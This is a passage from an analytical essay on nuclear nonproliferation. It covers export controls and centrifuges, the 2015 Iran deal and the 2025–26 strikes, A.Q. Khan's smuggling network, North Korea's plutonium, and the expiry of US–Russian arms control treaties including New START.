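Supporters said the exemption would bring more of India's industry under inspection. Critics replied that it rewarded a country for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. The exemption also made the rule look negotiable. China later sold Pakistan more reactors, arguing that they were covered by an agreement made before China joined the NSG in 2004. However, China might have made those sales anyway, and no country left the treaty over the exemption. India applied to join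 the NSG in 2016, but China has blocked its membership.

### Fissile material and the centrifuge

Export controls concentrate on fissile material because knowledge of how bombs work has spread widely since 1945 and many other components have ordinary uses. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium have few civilian uses and come from specialised plants. In the mid-2010s, Acton counted only 15 countries that operated plants able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

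Centrifuges made this chokepoint harder to control. The first enrichment plants were enormous and used as much electricity as a city, so one would have been difficult to build or hide. A centrifuge plant can be much smaller and needs far less power. It can also make either reactor fuel or weapons material, so a government can build one openly, under safeguards, and later switch to making weapons material.

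Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that controls on technology can no longer prevent proliferation. He and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had developed centrifuges with very few people and modest technical means. Kemp told MIT News (*3 Questions*) that the technological barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing became more advanced than a basic centrifuge requires. Poor management of research still holds some countries back, as in Libya and possibly Iraq. He would therefore put more effort into reducing the threats and the desire for status that make governments want a bomb.

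The usual reply is that slowing a programme is worthwhile even if controls cannot stop it. Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that even Kemp accepts that controls cause delay. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a country will abandon its programme, perhaps because a new government takes over or a threat recedes. If controls add five years, the chance that it gives up during that time is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% if they add one year. Such delay can matter, since Argentina and Brazil both turned back after their military governments fell. It also gives intelligence agencies more time to find the programme.

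The history of stolen designs gives this reply some support. Acton reports that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all use centrifuges based on technology taken illicitly from Urenco, a European enrichment company. If starting from scratch were easy, stealing would have been less attractive. Even with foreign designs, Iran took about two decades to get from its first centrifuge work in the 1980s to enriching uranium at its Natanz plant in 2006. Kemp could answer that weak organisation slowed Iran more than export controls did, and the dates alone don't show which mattered more.

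Kemp's evidence also comes from countries that tried to build centrifuges. It shows that controls would not have stopped most of them, but it cannot show how many governments never started because the work looked too slow or expensive. But controls can make detection harder if they lead a country to make its own parts, because it then leaves no trail of foreign purchases for spies to follow. Kemp's argument is stronger as a case against relying on controls alone than as a reason to drop them.

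### Does civilian nuclear help spread weapons?

Atoms for Peace, an American programme begun in the 1950s, spread reactors and training abroad on the assumption that civilian help was fairly safe. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) challenged this with data on more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons, especially if they faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects train scientists and make a bomb look cheaper, which tempts leaders who feel insecure.

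Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning weapons-grade material, help with bomb design or help with building enrichment or plutonium plants. Ordinary civilian assistance had no clear effect.

The IAEA also gives technical aid, which puts it in the awkward position of promoting the technology it inspects. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries that received aid related to making or processing nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

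*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is more reassuring about power stations, finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. The programmes make a country better able to build one, but they attract attention and leave it dependent on foreign fuel and parts, so it has more to lose from sanctions. American pressure on South Korea in the 1970s worked partly through this dependence.

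These findings conflict less than they seem to, because research reactors, power stations and plutonium plants are very different kinds of help. All of the studies share one weakness, though. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is. Suppliers may also turn away the buyers they most suspect of wanting a bomb, which would make the help look safer than it is. Civilian sales can also strengthen the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined partly to get Western nuclear technology. Overall, the evidence supports strict limits on selling enrichment and plutonium plants much more strongly than limits on selling power reactors.

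### Latent capability as leverage and as a target

Researchers usually measure latent capability by whether a country has a plant that can produce fissile material. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach built the standard dataset, described in *Almost Nuclear* (2015). It lists 253 enrichment and plutonium-extraction facilities built between 1939 and 2012, with details such as each one's size, whether it was secret and whether inspectors had access.

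Counting facilities is simple but can mislead. Unless a researcher separates facilities by size, a laboratory that handles a few grams of plutonium counts the same as a plant that could supply dozens of bombs. The count also omits undiscovered plants and does not show whether a country could turn the material into a working weapon.

Latent capability might deter attack, since an attacker would have to worry that its victim would respond by building a bomb. It might also give a government something to bargain with. Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that bargaining works best at a moderate level of capability. A country with too little cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb, while rivals of a country with too much see little point in offering it concessions because they doubt its promise to stop. Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) likewise finds that latency can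 bring influence, but that a country that seems to be racing for a weapon risks provoking a preventive strike. By contrast, *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), by Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, finds that latency brings few benefits.

Whether a country's latent nuclear capability provokes an attack seems to depend on how hostile its relations with other states are. Nobody has bombed the enrichment plants in Japan, Germany, the Netherlands or Brazil. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either country could make enough material for a weapon. Syria did not rebuild, but Iraq expanded its weapons effort and moved to secret enrichment. Iran's latent capability won it relief from sanctions in 2015, in exchange for limits on its program, and drew an attack ten years later.

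### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. After years of sanctions and talks, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany in July 2015.

Iran accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, to remove the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium, and to buy listed nuclear and dual-use goods only through a channel that the other parties supervised. Inspectors could monitor its uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, so Iran would have had trouble supplying a secret plant.

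The main American measure was the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. Building a usable bomb from it would take at least several more months.

| | Before the talks succeeded | Limit under the deal | Just before the June 2025 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment (share of uranium-235) | Almost 20% | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | Several tonnes | About 0.2 tonnes | About 9.9 tonnes |
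| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | About 6,100 | About 20,000, many of them better models |
| Estimated time to one weapon's worth of material | 2–3 months | About 12 months | Probably less than a week |

Critics of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal objected that its limits were temporary. The cap on centrifuges was to last ten years from January 2016, and the caps on enrichment and stockpiles were to last fifteen. President Obama conceded in 2015 that the estimated time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb could shrink almost to zero near the end of the fifteen years. But if the deal had survived, the caps on enrichment and stockpiles would remain in force until January 2031.

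President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Iran kept to those limits for another year and then broke them step by step. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60% that April. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) calls the withdrawal a warning against abandoning an effective agreement without a workable alternative. The association campaigns for such agreements, but events support it on this point, since renewed sanctions did not produce the stricter deal Trump wanted and Iran's programme grew well beyond its size before 2015.

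### The strikes, the war and the missing uranium

American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The IAEA estimated that by 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten weapons by the IAEA's usual measure.

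Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. It also prevented the inspection of a fourth plant, at Isfahan. Iran had told the IAEA about this plant on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

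The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* cites officials who said that Iran had offered to pause enrichment for several years, then resume it on a scale tied to planned research reactors, without stockpiling enriched uranium gas. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February.

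Accounts differ on how much the 2026 war has affected Iran's nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that some were hit, while The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports no major strikes on them since June 2025. Both could be true if the later damage was minor. The Arms Control Association judged in June that the new attacks had not fundamentally changed the programme.

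A memorandum that month was supposed to end the fighting and allow 60 days for nuclear talks. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver. Iran's foreign minister says that fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire. By late November the talks had stalled, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its stockpile and not enrich again. Iran is willing to discuss its uranium enriched to 60% but refuses to send it abroad.

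The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need to make material for a weapon, because Iran lost its known enrichment plants. Nobody outside Iran can say by how much, since that depends on where the uranium is and whether a hidden plant could enrich it further. The delay from the 2015 deal may have been shorter, but inspectors could measure it.

As of November 2026, inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say that no technical obstacle prevents inspection of the bombed sites. Iran replies that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and could use what inspectors learn to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman described this security problem in arms control generally. It is unusually acute here because one of the governments asking for inspections has been at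 war with Iran for nine months.

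## How Pakistan, the Khan network and North Korea got past the controls

Pakistan and North Korea both built nuclear weapons despite export controls and years of American pressure. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs in the Netherlands, used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Western governments had warnings at almost every stage. They could probably have slowed Khan considerably, but it is much less clear that they could have kept Pakistan or North Korea from getting the bomb.

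### Khan's years in the Netherlands

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after his country lost a war with India in 1971. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the decision did not violate it. Bhutto first tried to buy a plutonium plant from France.

Khan offered a different route. From 1972 he worked for FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that did research for the enrichment company Urenco. In December 1975 he went to Pakistan on holiday and did not come back.

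By then a colleague was already suspicious. Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, said Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. According to the reconstruction in the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo on how the authorities treated Veerman, he then telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975 to report a foreign colleague, and called again when nothing happened. Officials could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In September 1976 he told the company's directors everything, with an officer of the Dutch security service in the room, but Khan had been gone for nine months.

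In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked for photographs of secret material. About three months later the firm applied for permission to dismiss Veerman. The security service has no record of speaking to him again until July 1979.

The Dutch government may also have had a chance to stop Khan. It suspected in 1975 that he was a spy, according to the National Security Archive (2010), which published American documents on the case. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reported that Ruud Lubbers, a minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the Dutch had left Khan alone in 1975 and again in 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more by watching him.

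Lubbers's account of 1975 fits poorly with the American documents. Until 1978 US intelligence analysts assumed that Pakistan would make its bomb from plutonium and thought it "highly unlikely" that any country could start a secret centrifuge programme without the United States noticing. One part of the CIA may have kept its interest in Khan from the analysts. If it did not, detection failed in both the United States and the Netherlands, though the Dutch failure was mostly that nobody followed up what Veerman had reported.

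### Legal purchases and 300 protests

Back in Pakistan, Khan needed parts and machines that industrial firms in Europe and North America made for ordinary customers. The suppliers' trigger list did not yet cover these, so many of his purchases were legal. British customs officials noticed a suspicious pattern in 1978. That November, Britain banned exports of one important type of equipment and asked other suppliers to do the same. But an order had already gone through, and Pakistan soon learned to make its own copies.

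The United States joined the campaign and sent about 300 diplomatic protests over the next three years. According to the National Security Archive (2011), a West German diplomat replied that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a lot there. Swedish officials worried about how to control goods that were not on the agreed list.

Even Britain had mixed feelings about export controls. In August 1979 Hurd, then a Foreign Office minister, wrote in a letter that they should be kept to a minimum for the sake of the economy, and that few countries besides the United States had followed Britain's earlier controls (Hurd 1979, *Pages 35-36 from FCO 96959*). He still thought it worth delaying Pakistan's nuclear programme to leave time for a political solution.

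According to *US & British Tried to Delay the Pakistani Nuclear Programme* (Malik, 2011), the US arms control agency claimed that the tighter controls caused a "two-year delay" in Pakistan's enrichment work. The agency was judging its own campaign, but American forecasts offer a rough check. In January 1979 US intelligence thought Pakistan would probably test a uranium bomb in 1984. By August 1987 Washington had information that the plant at Kahuta had enriched uranium to weapons grade. Kahuta may have reached that level earlier, so the programme ran at most about three years behind the forecast, and ordinary engineering problems could explain some of the lag. A delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess.

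### The Afghan war and American sanctions

In April 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan under a law that barred aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without full safeguards. Pakistan carried on, and by June the Carter administration had concluded that its policy had "reached a dead end". It began to aim only to stop Pakistan from testing a bomb or passing the technology on.

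The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. Within weeks the US defence secretary told China's Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside "for the time being". Under President Reagan, Congress waived the sanctions law for five years, and Pakistan received a six-year, $3.2 billion aid package. Officials hoped a better-armed Pakistan would feel less need for a bomb.

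American intelligence was now good. In July 1982 Reagan's envoy Vernon Walters told Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia, that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" that Pakistani agents were ordering weapon components abroad. Zia denied it and renewed his promises. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* shows that by December Secretary of State George Shultz was warning Reagan of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances", but the aid continued.

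In 1985 some senators wanted to make US aid to Pakistan depend on the president stating each year that the country neither had a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. The White House got them to drop the second condition, so Pakistan could work on a bomb and keep the aid as long as it did not finish one. Another law that year required the government to cut off aid to any recipient that illegally bought material in the United States for a nuclear weapon.

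In July 1987 customs officers arrested Arshed Pervez, who was trying to buy supplies for Kahuta and had offered an official a bribe for an export licence. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, urged Reagan to apply the new law (National Security Archive, 2013). A court convicted Pervez, but Reagan continued aid to Pakistan on grounds of national security. The United States stopped the aid in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

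In the 1980s Washington had the information and the legal power to act, but lacked the political will. Reagan's officials had a serious argument against acting. One American report warned that Pakistan might decide it had nothing to lose by building or even testing a weapon, according to Asia News Network's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option*. The aid cut-offs of 1979 and 1990 did not end the programme. The policy partly worked by the lower standard that Carter's officials had adopted. Pakistan did not test until 1998, two weeks after India did, but by then Khan had been selling the technology for about a decade.

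### From buyer to seller

Khan's purchasing network already had suppliers, middlemen and ways of moving goods, and in the late 1980s he began to use it for exports. Iran was the first customer and received centrifuge drawings and samples. The BBC's *AQ Khan* reports that at one meeting his representatives offered the Iranians what was basically a menu with prices. North Korea got about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Pakistan had obtained ballistic missile technology from North Korea in exchange for nuclear technology, according to an expert quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*. How much of this trade Pakistan's government approved is still disputed.

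Libya placed the largest order, for a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges. Khan also supplied uranium gas and a weapon design. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that the plant needed about a million parts, many of which the network made in a factory in Malaysia. The CIA thought Khan had charged $100 million, but the Libyans told the agency they had thought the price was $200 million.

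By 2003 Western intelligence agencies had informants inside the Khan network. On 4 October that year the *BBC China*, a German-flagged cargo ship bound for Tripoli, made an unplanned stop at the Italian port of Taranto. American and Italian authorities removed five containers of centrifuge parts there. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* describes the seizure as a joint CIA and MI6 operation. The seizure gave the American and British governments evidence they could use without exposing their informants.

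Libya publicly gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December. The seizure was only one of several causes, though it made the nuclear programme harder to deny. Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, had wanted to escape sanctions for years, and his officials had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States that March, as the invasion of Iraq was beginning.

The penalties were light. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him almost at once. He later retracted the confession, and his house arrest ended in 2009. In 1983, a Dutch court had sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court threw out the verdict because of procedural errors. The Dutch government did not pursue the case, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The criminal file later disappeared, and Dutch archivists think officials probably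 destroyed it under the normal rules.

Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman, told a court in 1985 that he had regularly supplied Khan's project since 1977. An appeal court reduced his one-year prison term to a suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders, about €9,000, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted*. He kept supplying Khan, and another court convicted him in 2005. Detection had worked twenty years earlier, but enforcement failed because the fine was only a minor business expense.

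### What Libya could not buy

Much of Libya's equipment never left its packing crates. One explanation is that Libya lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by doing a job and cannot fully write down. A centrifuge's rotor spins so fast that a small fault can destroy it, and drawings and parts do not teach a team to recognise such faults. RUSI also mentions the weakness of Libya's state institutions and the poor quality of some of Khan's goods, many of them second-hand machines from Pakistan.

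Libya gave up while parts were still arriving, so its failure may reflect a lack of time more than a lack of ability. The other two customers, Iran and North Korea, did much better with much less help from Khan. Iran developed at least ten models of centrifuge from the drawings and samples it bought. A visiting American scientist saw what appeared to be about 2,000 working centrifuges in North Korea in 2010, roughly a decade after the two dozen from Khan arrived. Both countries had built up teams of engineers and bought many parts themselves.

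Bought equipment therefore seems to save time mainly for countries that already have a competent organisation. This agrees with Kemp, who blamed Libya's trouble on poor management. It also means that the need for tacit knowledge slows a country down but does not stop it, since engineers can acquire that knowledge at home if their government gives them enough years.

### North Korea's plutonium

The inspectors in North Korea did their job well. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let them in until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated.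 The samples pointed to separation in three different years, not only in 1990 as North Korea had declared.

North Korea had therefore made more plutonium than it admitted, possibly enough for one or two bombs. American satellites also spotted two sites where it seemed to have hidden the waste. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of past production. The Clinton administration was considering air strikes when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped restart talks.

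Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down its working reactor and its plutonium-extraction plant, stopped building two larger reactors, and let inspectors monitor the freeze. About 8,000 used fuel rods went into sealed storage. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. The deal postponed inspection of the waste sites for years.

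The working reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so the eight-year freeze prevented the production of about 48 kilograms, enough for six bombs at 8 kilograms each. The CIA estimated that the two larger reactors would have produced 275 kilograms a year, enough for 34 bombs, or about 100 over three years. North Korea might not have finished those reactors even without the freeze, because its economy collapsed in the 1990s, but the reactors decayed during the freeze and have never run. The agreement probably did more to limit the number of North Korean bombs than to delay the first one.

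Both sides fell short of their promises. The first power reactor was due around 2003, but builders poured its first concrete only in August 2002. North Korea was buying enrichment technology, although the Agreed Framework committed it to keep an earlier pledge to South Korea not to enrich uranium. In October 2002 American officials confronted it with their evidence. They said it admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003 and extracted the plutonium from the stored rods.

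Critics of President George W. Bush say that he gave up a working freeze on plutonium because of an enrichment programme that was years from producing a bomb. His defenders reply that sending more oil would have rewarded cheating. The critics have the better case on timing, because the stored rods held enough plutonium for several bombs and North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. But the freeze would not have covered the enrichment plants, which now account for much of the country's growing supply of bomb material.

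The main failure was enforcement. The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, more than three years after North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely because China and Russia objected. North Korea tested five more bombs between 2009 and 2017. Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 it had assembled around 60 warheads and had enough fissile material for at least 90.

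North Korea's capacity to enrich uranium is still growing. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in November 2026 that the country had begun another extension to its original enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October. Inspectors have had no access since 2009, so the agency relies on satellite images and open sources, which cannot show how many centrifuges are inside. A South Korean minister said in 2025 that four enrichment plants were running. President Trump wants to meet Kim Jong Un, who has said he could return to talks if Washington respects North Korea's status as a nuclear state.

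### Determined states or distracted governments?

One reading of these cases is that controls cannot stop a determined state. Asterisk roughly takes this view, arguing that a country willing to accept the consequences would succeed with time and luck. Another is that governments had the information but put other priorities first. Hard pressure from governments is more likely to work if the second reading is right.

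The results favour the first reading for Pakistan after about 1979. Pakistan feared India, considered the bomb a matter of national survival and twice accepted losing American aid. North Korea has endured much harsher sanctions. Taiwan and Libya gave up their weapons programmes under pressure, but Taiwan depended on American protection, and Libya had less to fear from its neighbours and had made little progress for the money it spent.

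The second reading is more convincing for the years before 1979 and for the network. If the Dutch had arrested Khan in 1975, Pakistan would have had to develop a centrifuge largely from scratch, just as France was about to abandon the plutonium plant. That might have taken it several more years, though Kemp's evidence suggests it would have succeeded eventually. Stopping the network required long prison sentences for a few dozen suppliers and pressure on Pakistan, which Washington was reluctant to apply. It did not require changing a government's mind about its own security.

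Intelligence agencies also had a reason to wait, because arresting one supplier could warn the others. Watching the network for years helped them expose the whole operation in 2003, but it also gave Khan time to equip Iran and North Korea.

### Resolution 1540 and ship interdiction

The network's exposure led to two main fixes to the controls. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw any help to private groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also guard sensitive materials and control their exports and borders. Because the resolution applies to every country, it covers places outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, such as Malaysia and Dubai.

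More than 180 governments have reported to the UN on what they have done, and many have passed new laws. But a law may change little in a country with few trained customs officers, and the resolution sets no penalty for governments that neglect it. In addition, its obligations on trafficking are aimed at private actors, whereas Khan worked partly from inside a state programme.

The other repair was the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in May 2003 and more than 100 countries now support. Its members agree to search suspicious cargo in their own ports and waters. On the high seas, a ship can normally be searched only with permission from the country whose flag it flies, so the United States signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries with large shipping registers to get that permission quickly. American officials have credited the initiative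 with the *BBC China* seizure, but the intelligence work that led to the seizure began years before the initiative.

RUSI observes that nobody has since found a network like Khan's or made a seizure as important. That may mean the repairs to the controls worked, but it could also mean that few countries now want to buy or that sellers hide better. Iran and North Korea have continued to buy parts abroad through their own agents, and North Korea helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, three years after Resolution 1540.

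North Korea is now the most likely successor to Khan, because it has the technology, needs money and already runs smuggling operations. Its leaders would probably have to approve any sale, so laws against private traffickers would not be enough to stop one. UN sanctions ban such exports, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that investigated violations. The United States and ten other countries have since set up their own monitoring team without a UN mandate.

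## Why some nuclear agreements ended and others lasted

Pakistan and North Korea built their weapons by evading controls or leaving them. The limits on American and Russian arsenals ended more openly, when one government withdrew, stopped taking part or let an agreement run out. New START, the last of these limits, expired on 5 February 2026. The 1963 ban on atmospheric tests, the hotline and the rules for warships at sea are still in force. These measures forbid little that either government now wants to do, which is probably much of the reason they have lasted. For the same reason, an agreement's survival is weak evidence that it reduced the danger.

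### How agreements end

A government that wants to leave a treaty usually gives notice and withdraws. It can instead suspend its participation while remaining a party, as Russia did with New START. Some agreements expire, as SALT I and START I did. Others never take effect because a party does not ratify them, which happened to SALT II, START II and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A party can also secretly violate a treaty without leaving it, as the United States accused Russia of doing under the INF Treaty.

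In the United States, leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. Joining requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from several treaties without a vote in Congress.

### The ABM and INF treaties

In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left the following June. Bush argued that the treaty stopped his government from defending Americans against missiles from terrorists or hostile states such as North Korea, and that Russia was no longer an enemy. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based MIRVs.

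No race to build missile defences followed the end of the ABM Treaty. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles. The treaty had allowed 100, but had banned a defence of the whole country. In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and other new weapons as an answer to American defences. Russia may have wanted these weapons anyway, but American supporters of the treaty had long warned of such a reaction.

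The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, giving Russia's 9M729 cruise missile as its main reason. Another reason was China, which had never joined the treaty. The American admiral Harry Harris told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

Russia, in turn, accused the United States of installing launchers in eastern Europe that could fire banned cruise missiles. The US government said the launchers could fire only defensive interceptors. But 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family, which gave the Russian complaint some support.

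Russia and the United States have both since returned to missiles of this range. Russia now has the Oreshnik. The United States is close to deploying its own, according to *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), the text of a speech by the State Department's under secretary for arms control.

### The suspension and expiry of New START

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly wanted to defeat it in Ukraine (Isachenkov, 2026). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) also blames American missile defences and says that the United States committed a "material breach". Russia stopped sending data under the treaty, and the United States stopped sending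 its own in response.

Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, interprets Russia's suspension of the treaty as an attempt to use it as leverage over American support for Ukraine. This fits Russia's decision not to withdraw and its promise to stay within the numerical limits.

Russia seems to have largely kept that promise. The State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The department had no inspectors in Russia and relied on satellites and other intelligence, which can apparently detect a fairly small excess, but not with much confidence.

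New START allowed only one extension, which Putin and President Biden used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the treaty's limits informally for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like "a good idea", but his government never formally replied.

DiNanno gave the American reasons the day after New START expired. The treaty did not cover China, Russia's tactical weapons, or Russia's new nuclear-powered missile and torpedo. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, made the complaint using a grid of three countries and two kinds of weapon, intercontinental and shorter-range. He said the treaty had covered only two of the six boxes (Hudson Institute, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty*, 2026).

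Yeaw's grid makes the treaty look narrower than it was, because those two boxes hold about 70% of the three countries' usable warheads. But the treaty capped only the deployed ones, which are fewer than half of the total. DiNanno also overstated his case when he said that Russia had failed to remove or destroy its tactical weapons after the pledges it made in 1991 and 1992. Even by the lower estimate, Russia's tactical stockpile fell by nearly 10,000 warheads. He is right that a large imbalance remains, since Russia has roughly 1,500 to 1,800 tactical warheads and the United States has about 200.

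The argument about China is the most important. DiNanno said China was on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It had about 620 in January 2026, so it would need to add 76 to 95 a year to reach 1,000. SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 in 2025, but growth could speed up because China has built hundreds of new missile silos.

China's nuclear buildup is a good reason to want a wider treaty, but it does not by itself justify dropping the limits on Russia. If the United States must deter both countries at once, a cap on Russia's weapons makes that easier. The case for letting the cap lapse is that the United States may need to deploy more weapons of its own. DiNanno called the expiry the end of "unilateral restraint" and said the president could now order an expansion.

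### Informal restraint and the Shenzhen declaration

On the day the treaty expired, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed to observe its terms for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed that the two sides had discussed arms control but said he found an informal extension hard to imagine. Twelve days later Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement". Meanwhile the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. So there was probably no deal, only a conditional promise from Russia, while the American government had not yet decided what to do.

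Informal restraint has worked before. SALT I expired in 1977, but the United States and the Soviet Union continued to observe it while they negotiated SALT II, and then broadly kept to SALT II until 1986. Lewis and Stein (2026) report in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, cites the gap after SALT I expired to dispute the common claim that 2026 brought the first period without limits since 1972.

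Conditions were better in those earlier gaps because, for most of the time, the two governments were negotiating a replacement or had already signed one. Lewis and Stein add that the limits mean little without New START's definitions and verification, since each side can decide what counts toward them. Russia, for example, can choose whether to classify the Oreshnik as an intercontinental or a shorter-range missile.

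Little information was lost when New START expired, because the United States and Russia had stopped exchanging data three years earlier. But the expiry removed the legal basis for restarting the exchange. The Federation of American Scientists expects both militaries to plan more for the worst case. The United States has also cut funding for the offices that would work on a new agreement.

The American position on replacing New START has been inconsistent. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Trump told *The New York Times* he would make a deal with Russia without China. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) quotes his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, saying four weeks later that real arms control was impossible without China. China replied that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage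 and that the two countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. By August, a source told *Kommersant* that Russia and the United States were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new offers.

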